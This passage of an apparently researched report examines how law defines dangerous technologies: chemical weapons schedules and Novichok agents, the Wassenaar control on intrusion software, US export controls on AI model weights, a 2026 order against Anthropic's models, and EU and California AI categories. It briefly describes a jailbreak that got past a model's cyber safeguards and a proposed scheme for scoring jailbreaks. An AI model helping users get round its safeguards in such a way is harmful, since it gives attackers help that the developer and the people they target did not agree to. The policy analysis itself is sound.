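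Russia then objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the Conference. Russia offered to merge them, but the three sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the disputed group, and in November the Conference adopted both texts together by consensus. The Secretariat merged Russia's narrow versions of the Novichok families into the broad ones, which left four new entries in Schedule 1. The objections delayed the joint proposal by about eight months, since it would otherwise have taken effect around October 2019.

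OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gave the date of entry into force as 7 June 2020. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that a member did not have to declare a facility it had already dismantled by then. Russia had announced in April 2018, a month after the Salisbury attack, that it would demolish buildings at its chemical weapons research centre in Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists said the Novichoks originated. Setting a start date in advance gives members time to prepare, but it also lets them dismantle facilities they would otherwise have to declare.

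The schedules describe the new families of chemicals by structure, and the OPCW's official texts do not call them Novichoks. The inspectors at Salisbury reported only that the toxic chemical they found matched the one Britain had identified. Leaving out the name helped the members agree, because Russia could vote to list the chemicals without accepting a name that tied them to a Soviet programme it said had never existed.

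### Outside the schedules again

In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Germany, where doctors treated him, asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW's analysis found another nerve agent of the Novichok type, which combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither. In April, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that gaps in the new entries could let somebody develop close relatives of the listed agents. Kelle concluded that no list will ever be complete.

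The poisoning was still illegal, but members could not make Russia account for it. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members formally asked Russia four questions, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address them. The Convention also allows a member to demand a challenge inspection on another's territory. Kelle doubted that an inspection would prove who had poisoned Navalny and expected it to deepen the split among members.

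Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European countries said laboratories had found a rare natural toxin in samples from his body and announced they were reporting Russia to the OPCW, according to Lawless, a reporter for the Associated Press. This time the dispute was about the Convention's general definition. In Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*, a Russian representative argues that the toxin falls outside the Convention, so the OPCW cannot consider the case. Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, a legal analysis, concludes the opposite. Most toxins come from living things and so fall under the separate treaty on biological weapons, but the Convention also covers them because they are toxic chemicals.

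The Lieber Institute's reading fits the text better, since Article II defines a toxic chemical by what it does and makes no exception for natural ones. But Russia's argument shows that even an up-to-date definition can leave room for a government to deny that it applies. The European countries had a practical reason to choose the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the biological treaty has no system for checking compliance.

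### Aerosols and the police

The exception for law enforcement gave governments another way around the ban. It lets police use tear gas against rioters, but some governments also became interested in chemicals that act on the central nervous system and can make people lose consciousness. A government could develop these chemicals for its army and say they were for its police. In 2002 Russian forces used an aerosol of such chemicals to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre, and it killed more than 100 of the hostages.

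Listing central nervous system-acting chemicals would have been difficult, because many are medicines. Australia, Switzerland and the United States instead asked members to agree on how to read the Convention's law enforcement exception. The Executive Council adopted a decision in March 2021, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Its preamble repeats that the Convention's prohibitions "are not limited to chemicals specifically listed" in the schedules. On 1 December the Conference adopted a decision with the same title, which 52 members had co-sponsored, according to the OPCW (2021). The Swiss government's announcement, *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021), summarised the effect as a ban on using these aerosols in national law enforcement.

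The vote was 85 to 10, according to a US State Department statement in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The headline is wrong to call the chemicals nerve agents, which are a different group that the Convention already covered. The 85 countries in favor were almost nine-tenths of those voting for or against, well above the two-thirds required, but less than half of the membership.

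Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told the news agency TASS that the decision ran counter to the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming, medicine and other fields. The objection about vagueness has some merit, because police cannot look up whether their aerosol falls under the decision. But a list would have brought back the problem of chemicals just outside it. The decision avoids this by restricting one use of the chemicals, spraying them at people, while leaving them available to hospitals.

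Such a decision is also quicker than amending Article II, which any one member could block. But it rests on a majority's reading of the treaty, so Russia can keep arguing that the 2021 decision misreads the text and does not bind it. A change to the schedules, by contrast, explicitly takes effect for all members under Article XV.

### What the scientific advisers said about AI

In 2025 a working group of the Scientific Advisory Board studied what AI means for the Convention. The group had 15 members from 14 countries and made 16 recommendations, which the OPCW (2026) published in March. None would change Article II or the schedules. Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) explain in their presentation of the results, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, that the group kept to science and technology and left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states.

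The group reported that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. AI tools that help chemists design molecules and plan how to make them could reduce the time and expertise needed to find one. The group therefore wanted the Secretariat to use such tools itself to look for "blind spots" in the schedules before others exploit them.

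If the search succeeds, members will face the choice that Western governments faced in the 1990s. Adding a newly found chemical to the schedules would bring it under inspection, but it would show everyone that the chemical was worth making. Members could list a broad family without identifying its most dangerous chemicals, though even the broad families listed in 2019 did not cover the agent used to poison Navalny.

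As new chemicals become faster to design, the general definition matters more, and so does the problem of proving intent. The group recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities. Its examples included acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, unusual patterns of queries on chemistry platforms, and attempts to hide who is asking. Because these signs describe behaviour, they could apply to a chemical that nobody has listed or named. The group wanted the OPCW to keep the list up to date in consultation with member states.

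The group also found that the Secretariat makes limited use of the data that members already declare under the schedules. About 90 members submit declarations, which run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of those members use non-standard formats, including handwriting, so staff type in the figures by hand. Without structured data, staff struggle to spot inconsistencies that might reveal a hidden programme. The group recommended an AI system to digitise and translate the declarations, with experts reviewing every record.

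## The export control on intrusion software, and controls on AI models

In December 2013, 41 governments agreed to restrict exports of tools for "intrusion software", their term for programs that get past the defences of computers and phones. This was an early attempt by states to agree on a definition of a dangerous software capability. The general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention classes a poison as a weapon according to its intended use. The software control instead defined intrusion software by what it does, and the definition also fitted programs that security companies use to protect their customers.

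### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The 41 governments were the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of weapons and of dual-use goods, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. Western countries had used its Cold War predecessor, COCOM, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. According to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, governments replaced COCOM partly to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high technology, and Russia became a founding member of the new body.

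The Wassenaar Arrangement is voluntary. Members agree on common lists, but each writes them into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license. One member could therefore allow a sale that another would refuse under identical wording. Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* explains that working groups discuss changes during the year and an annual plenary meeting adopts them. Every member must agree, so any one can block a new entry. Much of the work is minor. The Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records that the members also replaced an "and" with an "or" in one note that December, and defined tape-laying machines.

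Countries bring agreed entries into national law at different speeds. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) explains that the lists take effect automatically in some countries, while the EU generally copies them word for word and the United States has to write its own rule. According to New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, South Africa's law referred to the 2010 lists, so later entries did not apply there. Israel, which is not a member, had tied its law to the lists as members update them.

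### The 2013 wording

The proposals followed the Arab uprisings of 2011. Protesters who entered a state security building in Egypt found an offer to sell FinFisher, a European program for secretly monitoring computers, and reporters found that a French company had sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic. Britain proposed the entry on intrusion software, and France proposed one on systems that search traffic across networks as large as a whole country's. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the drafters had in mind products like FinFisher, which its makers marketed to secret police.

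Under the definition, intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract data, change data, or make a program run instructions that come from outside.

The members controlled the systems and software that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology (in export law, the know-how) for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, because each copy is different and, under such a control, anybody who crossed a border with an infected laptop could have broken the law. A spyware company therefore needed a licence to export the console its customers use, but not the program that ends up on a victim's phone. The digital rights group Access Now thought that people misunderstood the control partly because the definition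 of intrusion software was separate from the list of controlled items.

The drafters tried to protect ordinary work. They excluded some common programming tools, and cyberwar.nl's *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) points out that the controls did not apply to technology available to the general public.

### Defenders use the same techniques

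Suppose a bank hires a security company to find out whether criminals could break into its network. The testers use software that gets past the bank's protections and retrieves a file as proof. That software meets both parts of the definition, as FinFisher does. The bank, unlike a spyware victim, has agreed to this, but the 2013 definition did not mention the owner's consent.

The control on know-how caused more trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product normally tells the manufacturer privately, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. The explanation may include instructions for exploiting the flaw, which could count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the manufacturer was abroad, the researcher might need a licence. Public information was exempt, so the researcher could have posted the same details on a public website without one. The control thus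 discouraged researchers from reporting flaws privately, even though that was more responsible than publishing them.

The wording could delay urgent help, because licences take weeks and a company under attack may need a foreign specialist within hours. This is a problem even if, as a defender of the wording could argue, the definition only decides who has to ask for permission and officials can readily grant it to a bank's testers.

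### The American draft rule of 2015

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a US version of the control. It would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, and officials would normally have refused licences for products that exploited undisclosed flaws. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". Two colleagues in California might therefore have needed a licence to discuss a flaw if one of them was a foreign national.

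Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. In joint comments that July, the digital rights group EFF (2015) and its co-signers gave evidence that governments had used exported surveillance tools to abuse human rights, but warned that the draft rule would also restrict important tools for security research and testing. They wanted BIS to narrow the rule rather than abandon the idea.

BIS received more than 260 comments and dropped the draft. Researchers elsewhere were already subject to the 2013 wording. In 2015, for example, HP withdrew from a Tokyo contest that gave researchers prizes for demonstrating flaws, because it found Japan's version of the rules too complicated to comply with.

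### The exemptions of 2017 and the later US rule

In 2016 the United States asked the other members to remove the control on know-how. They did not agree, but in December 2017 they accepted narrower changes. The control on know-how no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it) or cyber incident response (sharing information needed to deal with an attack). The members also exempted ordinary software updates and replaced the word "operation" with "command and control", which describes a spyware console more closely.

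BIS published a new rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Under an exception in the rule, sellers can export most of the controlled products without a licence, but generally not to governments that the United States considers a security concern. The exception also excludes any sale in which the seller knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the product on a computer system without its owner's permission.

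BIS had thus kept the technical definition to decide which products to review, but decided which sales to stop by who the buyer was and whether the owner had consented. The EU took a similar approach in 2021, when it let member states control unlisted cyber-surveillance products if the exporter knows they may be used for repression. Like the general purpose criterion, both rules depend on intent, which officials cannot see.

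### Whether the control reduced sales

There is little evidence that the control reduced sales of intrusion software. Governments publish few of their licensing decisions, so outsiders cannot compare sales before and after 2013 and must rely on individual cases. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company whose leaked emails had shown sales to governments with poor human rights records. The company then needed separate permission for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, which was already insolvent, with supplying its spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence.

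These cases support the argument that a listed category at least gives officials and prosecutors something to enforce. But they came late, after a leak in Italy and a complaint by campaigners in Germany.

Israel is the main counterexample. Although it follows the lists, its defence ministry licensed NSO Group to sell the spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists. After newspapers exposed this in 2021, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries where its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. The definition had not changed, but the government had become more willing to refuse sales. The licensing policies of a few governments probably influenced the trade much more than the control did.

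### Controls outside the Arrangement since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the consensus rule a much bigger obstacle. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI describes debates that year about whether Russia could remain in the export control regimes and whether the regimes could survive. Western governments had also used the common lists to help decide what to stop selling to Russia, so any new entry that Russia approved could become another sanction against it.

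The other members have no practical way to remove Russia, since it would have to vote for its own expulsion. WorldECR (2024), a journal on export controls, summarises a report arguing that Russia stays partly so that it can veto proposals that might harm its interests. The report also attributes slow decisions to the unanimity rule and to having only one plenary a year.

SIPRI found that the regimes still made small updates to their lists in 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement also reported that it had updated its guidance on companies' internal compliance programmes and kept up technical contacts with two other regimes. This work is useful, but it does not settle what to do about new technology.

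Governments that wanted faster changes began writing matching controls into their own laws. In September 2024 BIS introduced controls on products such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and waived the licence for exports to countries with equivalent controls. A Japanese buyer, for example, could get the products more easily because Japan would control their resale in much the same way. A commentary on the think tank site CFISS counts eleven like-minded countries, nine of them in Europe, that had already adopted or announced their own controls. A year later the European Commission added items to the EU's list by itself for the first time, according to Stratfor's *EU* (2025).

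This arrangement removes Russia's veto and rewards countries for joining. But the countries don't settle the wording at a common meeting, so their texts can diverge. The arrangement also depends on each government publishing its definitions so that the others can copy them.

### The control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS applied export controls to AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mainly covered chips, but also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

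The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) summarises the definition as closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, where "closed-weight" means that the developer has not published the weights. A company would have needed a licence to sell a copy of such a model to a Brazilian firm, but not if it had already published the weights on the internet. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also extended the control to certain weights that companies produced outside the United States.

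This was a compute threshold, like the EU's lower one. It avoided the problem of 2013 because a developer could count the operations without asking whether attackers and defenders used the same technique. But compute is only a stand-in for ability, so a small model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computers would have escaped the control. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the cutoff would have risen as developers published better open models, without a new rule each time.

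On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations began, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so nobody ever had to comply. It called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", objecting to the policy as a whole rather than to where the line for models fell. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the auditors who work for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later, and that the press release announcing the change was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress.

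### The order to Anthropic

The definition was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when the department next used export controls on AI models, but the department did not rely on it.

On 9 June the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

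On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to "the Mythos or Fable models", according to a Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody that night.

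Lutnick identified the controlled items by product name and gave no compute threshold, capability or test result that another developer could have compared with its own model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter's stated legal basis was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule on products that might reach foreign military intelligence. In iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. An essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that the order covered every foreigner, although the military intelligence rule concerns a defined set of countries, and that Lutnick did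 not explain which military uses the models made possible.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. The lawyers also disagreed about what the department was controlling. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguished between controlling the weights, the dangerous content a model could produce, and any access to the running model. Weights fit export law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer abroad uses the model. Dangerous content might count as technology if it helps people to develop or use something already on the control list, such as software for cyberattacks. Controlling access is the hardest to justify. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had advised companies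 in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let BIS control such use.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models, including much weaker ones, and reported that they could find the same flaws and that every one could write the one piece of attack code Amazon had obtained. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check.

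The disagreement resembles the one over the 2013 wording, since attackers and defenders both routinely look for flaws in code. Even a published standard that prohibited helping to find software flaws would have covered many products besides Anthropic's. A workable standard would have to measure how much a model adds to what people can already do.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for such a standard on 18 June. They asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one model, whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

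The department relaxed the order as it had imposed it, by listing specific names. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. The passages quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) mention "protocols and standards" for "Covered Models" without explaining them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented. Both models were available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. One customer had sued over the order but dropped the case once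 access returned, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the lawsuit did not settle whether the order was legal.

### Proposals for a published standard

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The company began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. Under the first criterion, a jailbreak that produces only what weaker public models already produce would score low. This criterion would have helped Anthropic in June, but it also makes the distinction that the 2013 definition lacked.

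Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS had identified which technical features concerned it, it could publish a control under a temporary category that it keeps for new technologies. This would be a little like the unassigned codes that let WHO classify COVID-19 within a day, except that BIS would first have to define what the category covered.

The administration has kept its criteria secret instead. Under an executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter, developers voluntarily give the government an early look at "covered models". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a classified threshold determines which models are covered. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says officials reportedly finished the framework for carrying out the order in August but declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions*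 (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers among the things the public did not know. Secrecy may make it harder for adversaries to learn which abilities worry American officials, but other governments cannot write a matching control without seeing the threshold.

BIS finally removed the 10^26 definition on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the same rule, exporters now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. American export rules therefore contain a public, countable threshold for the chips that run AI models, but no longer one for the models.

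## Legal categories for AI in the European Union and US states

Governments have agreed more easily on what counts as an AI system than on which systems are dangerous. The OECD's definition of an AI system now appears, with small changes, in European law, a human rights treaty and American state law. The categories that determine who has legal duties differ much more. The EU classifies systems as "high-risk" based on what they are for, and models as having "systemic risk" based on how powerful they are. California, New York and Illinois use "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk".

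### The OECD definition and its copies

OECD governments adopted their definition in May 2019 and rewrote it in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. The OECD published an explanation for each edit. The 2019 text covered systems with "human-defined" objectives, but a language model picks up many objectives during training that no programmer spelled out, partly by imitating human writing, so the new text covers "explicit or implicit" objectives. The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covered systems that write text or make pictures. It replaced "real or virtual environments" with "physical or virtual" ones because the old wording implied that virtual environments were not real.

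The most important edit was probably adding the requirement that a system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. A thermostat arguably met the 2019 definition, because a person sets an objective of 20 degrees and the device decides when to switch on the boiler, which changes a real environment. It meets the 2023 definition only if comparing two temperatures counts as inferring.

The OECD was due to review its whole recommendation on AI by 2024 but updated the definition early, partly to align it with rules that the EU and Japan were preparing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed an AI law in 2021 that defined AI by a list of techniques. The list included ordinary statistical methods, and critics thought it would cover much existing software. Negotiators moved to the OECD's approach instead. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s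 comprehensive AI regulation* reported in late 2023 that the EU expected to use the new wording in the law. The table compares the results.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | California, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Must infer how to generate outputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs named | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | None |
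| Autonomy | "Designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary" | "Designed to operate with varying levels" | "Varies in its level" |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems "vary" | "May exhibit" it | Not mentioned |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, used the OECD's 2023 wording in its AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty's main change is to say that outputs "may" influence their environment, where the OECD wrote "can". Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty.

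The European Union changed more of the OECD's definition. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels", which the OECD had dropped because readers might think it described one system whose autonomy changes over time. The Act also puts autonomy and adaptiveness into the definition itself, while the OECD describes them in a separate sentence, so a company can argue that software with no autonomy is not AI under the Act. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". In February 2025 the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines that excluded some simple software, such as a program that predicts a share price by repeating its historical average.

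California used the OECD's definition of an AI system to define an "artificial intelligence model", although systems are the finished products that contain models. This probably does little harm, because California's law narrows the term to a much smaller group of models. Illinois took its definition of AI from an earlier state law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

Agreeing on this definition was fairly easy. Classifying a product as AI does not by itself create many duties for the company, so a government gives up little by accepting another body's wording.

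### High-risk: a test of use

Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. One is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as lifts and many medical devices do. Software that watches a lift's doorway and stops the doors from closing on somebody is a safety component, but software that predicts which floor will call next, to shorten the wait, normally is not.

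The other way depends on a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. Even a listed use can escape under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk of harm. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) can rely on this if the system only does one of the following:

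- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of something a person has already done
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review
- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make

A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them.

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Filtering and evaluating applicants is a listed use under employment, and a ranking based on predicted performance is profiling, so the software is high-risk. The company also sells a cheaper version that only converts CVs into a common layout. That is a narrow procedural task, so this version is exempt, even if both run on the same model. If the company then adds a feature that marks applicants as likely to resign early, the cheaper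 version loses its exemption.

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. Before selling the system, it must write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. Since a 2026 change to the Act, the database entry no longer includes a summary of those reasons. The public can see which exemption the provider claimed, but only an authority can request its reasons.

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III without a new law if the use falls under one of the eight headings and is at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block a change within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or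 the Council objects.

This procedure is much quicker than passing a law, but it works only within the existing headings. If officials came to think that chatbots sold as companions to lonely teenagers were as risky as hiring software, no heading would clearly cover the chatbots. The Commission would have to propose a new heading, and Parliament and the Council would have to pass it as legislation.

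### Late guidance and the 2026 postponement

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. Companies first needed guidelines on which systems were high-risk and technical standards for meeting the Act's broad requirements. The Act required the Commission to publish the guidelines, with examples of systems that were and were not high-risk, by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline. The standards matter because the Act requires, for example, that training data be "relevant" and "sufficiently representative", and a company that follows an official standard can presume that its data meet this requirement. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they did not.

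The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Its official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the product duties to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The postponement covers both the rules for deciding what is high-risk and the duties that follow, so a company can already work out that its software will be high-risk, but the classification has no consequences yet. The regulation did not postpone the Commission's duty to publish the guidelines.

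The regulation's preamble gives the reasons for the delay. Standards, guidance and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were all behind schedule. Starting on time would have raised companies' costs considerably, and without common guidance the member states might have interpreted the rules differently. The Commission had first proposed that the duties begin once it decided the supporting material was ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which companies can plan for. Fixed dates also prevent anyone from gaining more time by slowing work on the standards, many of which industry experts help write.

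More than a hundred civil society organisations opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law, saying it would weaken fundamental rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the delay to the Act's rules for high-risk systems as short as possible. Until those rules apply, people cannot rely on them when a flawed program rejects an applicant or causes a family to lose a benefit.

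The delay also has a less obvious drawback, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit went on the market, so a company can keep selling further copies. Under the old timetable, hiring software launched in November 2027 would have had to comply. Now the company can sell it unchanged in 2032 without complying, provided its customers are private firms. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

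Some delay was reasonable because companies could not follow standards that did not exist yet, but that does not explain why the exemption should be permanent. Its practical effect depends on which changes regulators count as "significant", because companies update most AI software often. If regulators count a new underlying model as significant, few products will stay exempt for long.

The amendment also changed the high-risk category. Lawmakers thought the old definition of "safety component" was unclear and might be too broad. The new definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. It excludes systems that only add convenience or improve performance, unless their failure would be dangerous. The amendment moved machinery out of the main regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements into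 the separate law on machines by August 2028.

### A new ban and a new residual category

The same regulation banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexual images. The AI Act already had a short list of forbidden practices, but the Commission cannot add to it by itself, as it can to Annex III. In January 2026, sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a public outcry. Parliament and the Council added the ban to a bill they were already negotiating, and the ban has applied since 2 December, about 11 months after the outcry. That is fast for European legislation, and it would probably have taken longer without an existing bill.

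The ban's wording addresses a problem that also arose with the 2013 control on intrusion software, where the same tool could have good and bad uses. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make such images. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without much technical work and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by setting out to make the images. The ban does not apply if the person in the picture has explicitly consented.

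A company cannot legally sell an image generator for advertising in the EU if it has no filters and anyone can get a realistic nude picture of a colleague with a simple request. The company can sell it if it keeps its filters up to date and fixes the gaps that people report, even if a determined user occasionally gets past them. The ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but otherwise only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexual activity. It does not cover an unwelcome realistic picture of the colleague in underwear unless the picture shows sexual activity.

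The amendment also gave the EU a small classification of AI systems. Some high-risk systems need an inspection by an outside body, and authorities have to record which types of AI each body is competent to inspect. A new Annex XIV provides codes for these types, including expert systems, machine learning on text, images, sound and other data, and generative AI. The last code, AIH 0401, covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, therefore start in the residual category, although companies already use them widely. The Commission can give agents their own code without a new law.

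### Systemic risk: a test of the model

The AI Act's other danger category applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In principle, a model can therefore drop out of the category when better ones appear.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies with such models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them.

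A developer can calculate in advance whether training a model will cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a company has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. Together they do 10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. If the company plans a 60-day run, it knows before it starts that it will use about 2 × 10^25 operations, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. It can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission decides.

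If the same company trained for only 20 days, it would use about 7 × 10^24 operations and the presumption would not apply. But the Commission could still designate the model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission would consider factors such as test results, the model's size and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has wide reach if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

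The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient chips, subject to the same veto as changes to Annex III. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of European and American rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers developments up to June 2026 and still gives the threshold as 10^25 operations. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Most developers do not publish operation counts, so the true totals are probably higher.

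Eighteen or more models cannot all match the most advanced one, so the presumption now covers more models than the definition behind it. Raising the threshold would narrow this gap, but it would also exclude some older models that can still cause as much harm as when they crossed it. The Commission has to choose between regulating the most advanced models and regulating the dangerous ones, and the Act's wording favours the first option.

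### Frontier models and catastrophic risk in the states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and designed for general use. The 10^26 threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the 2025 US control on model weights also used it. Any company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer", and one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue is a "large frontier developer" with extra duties.

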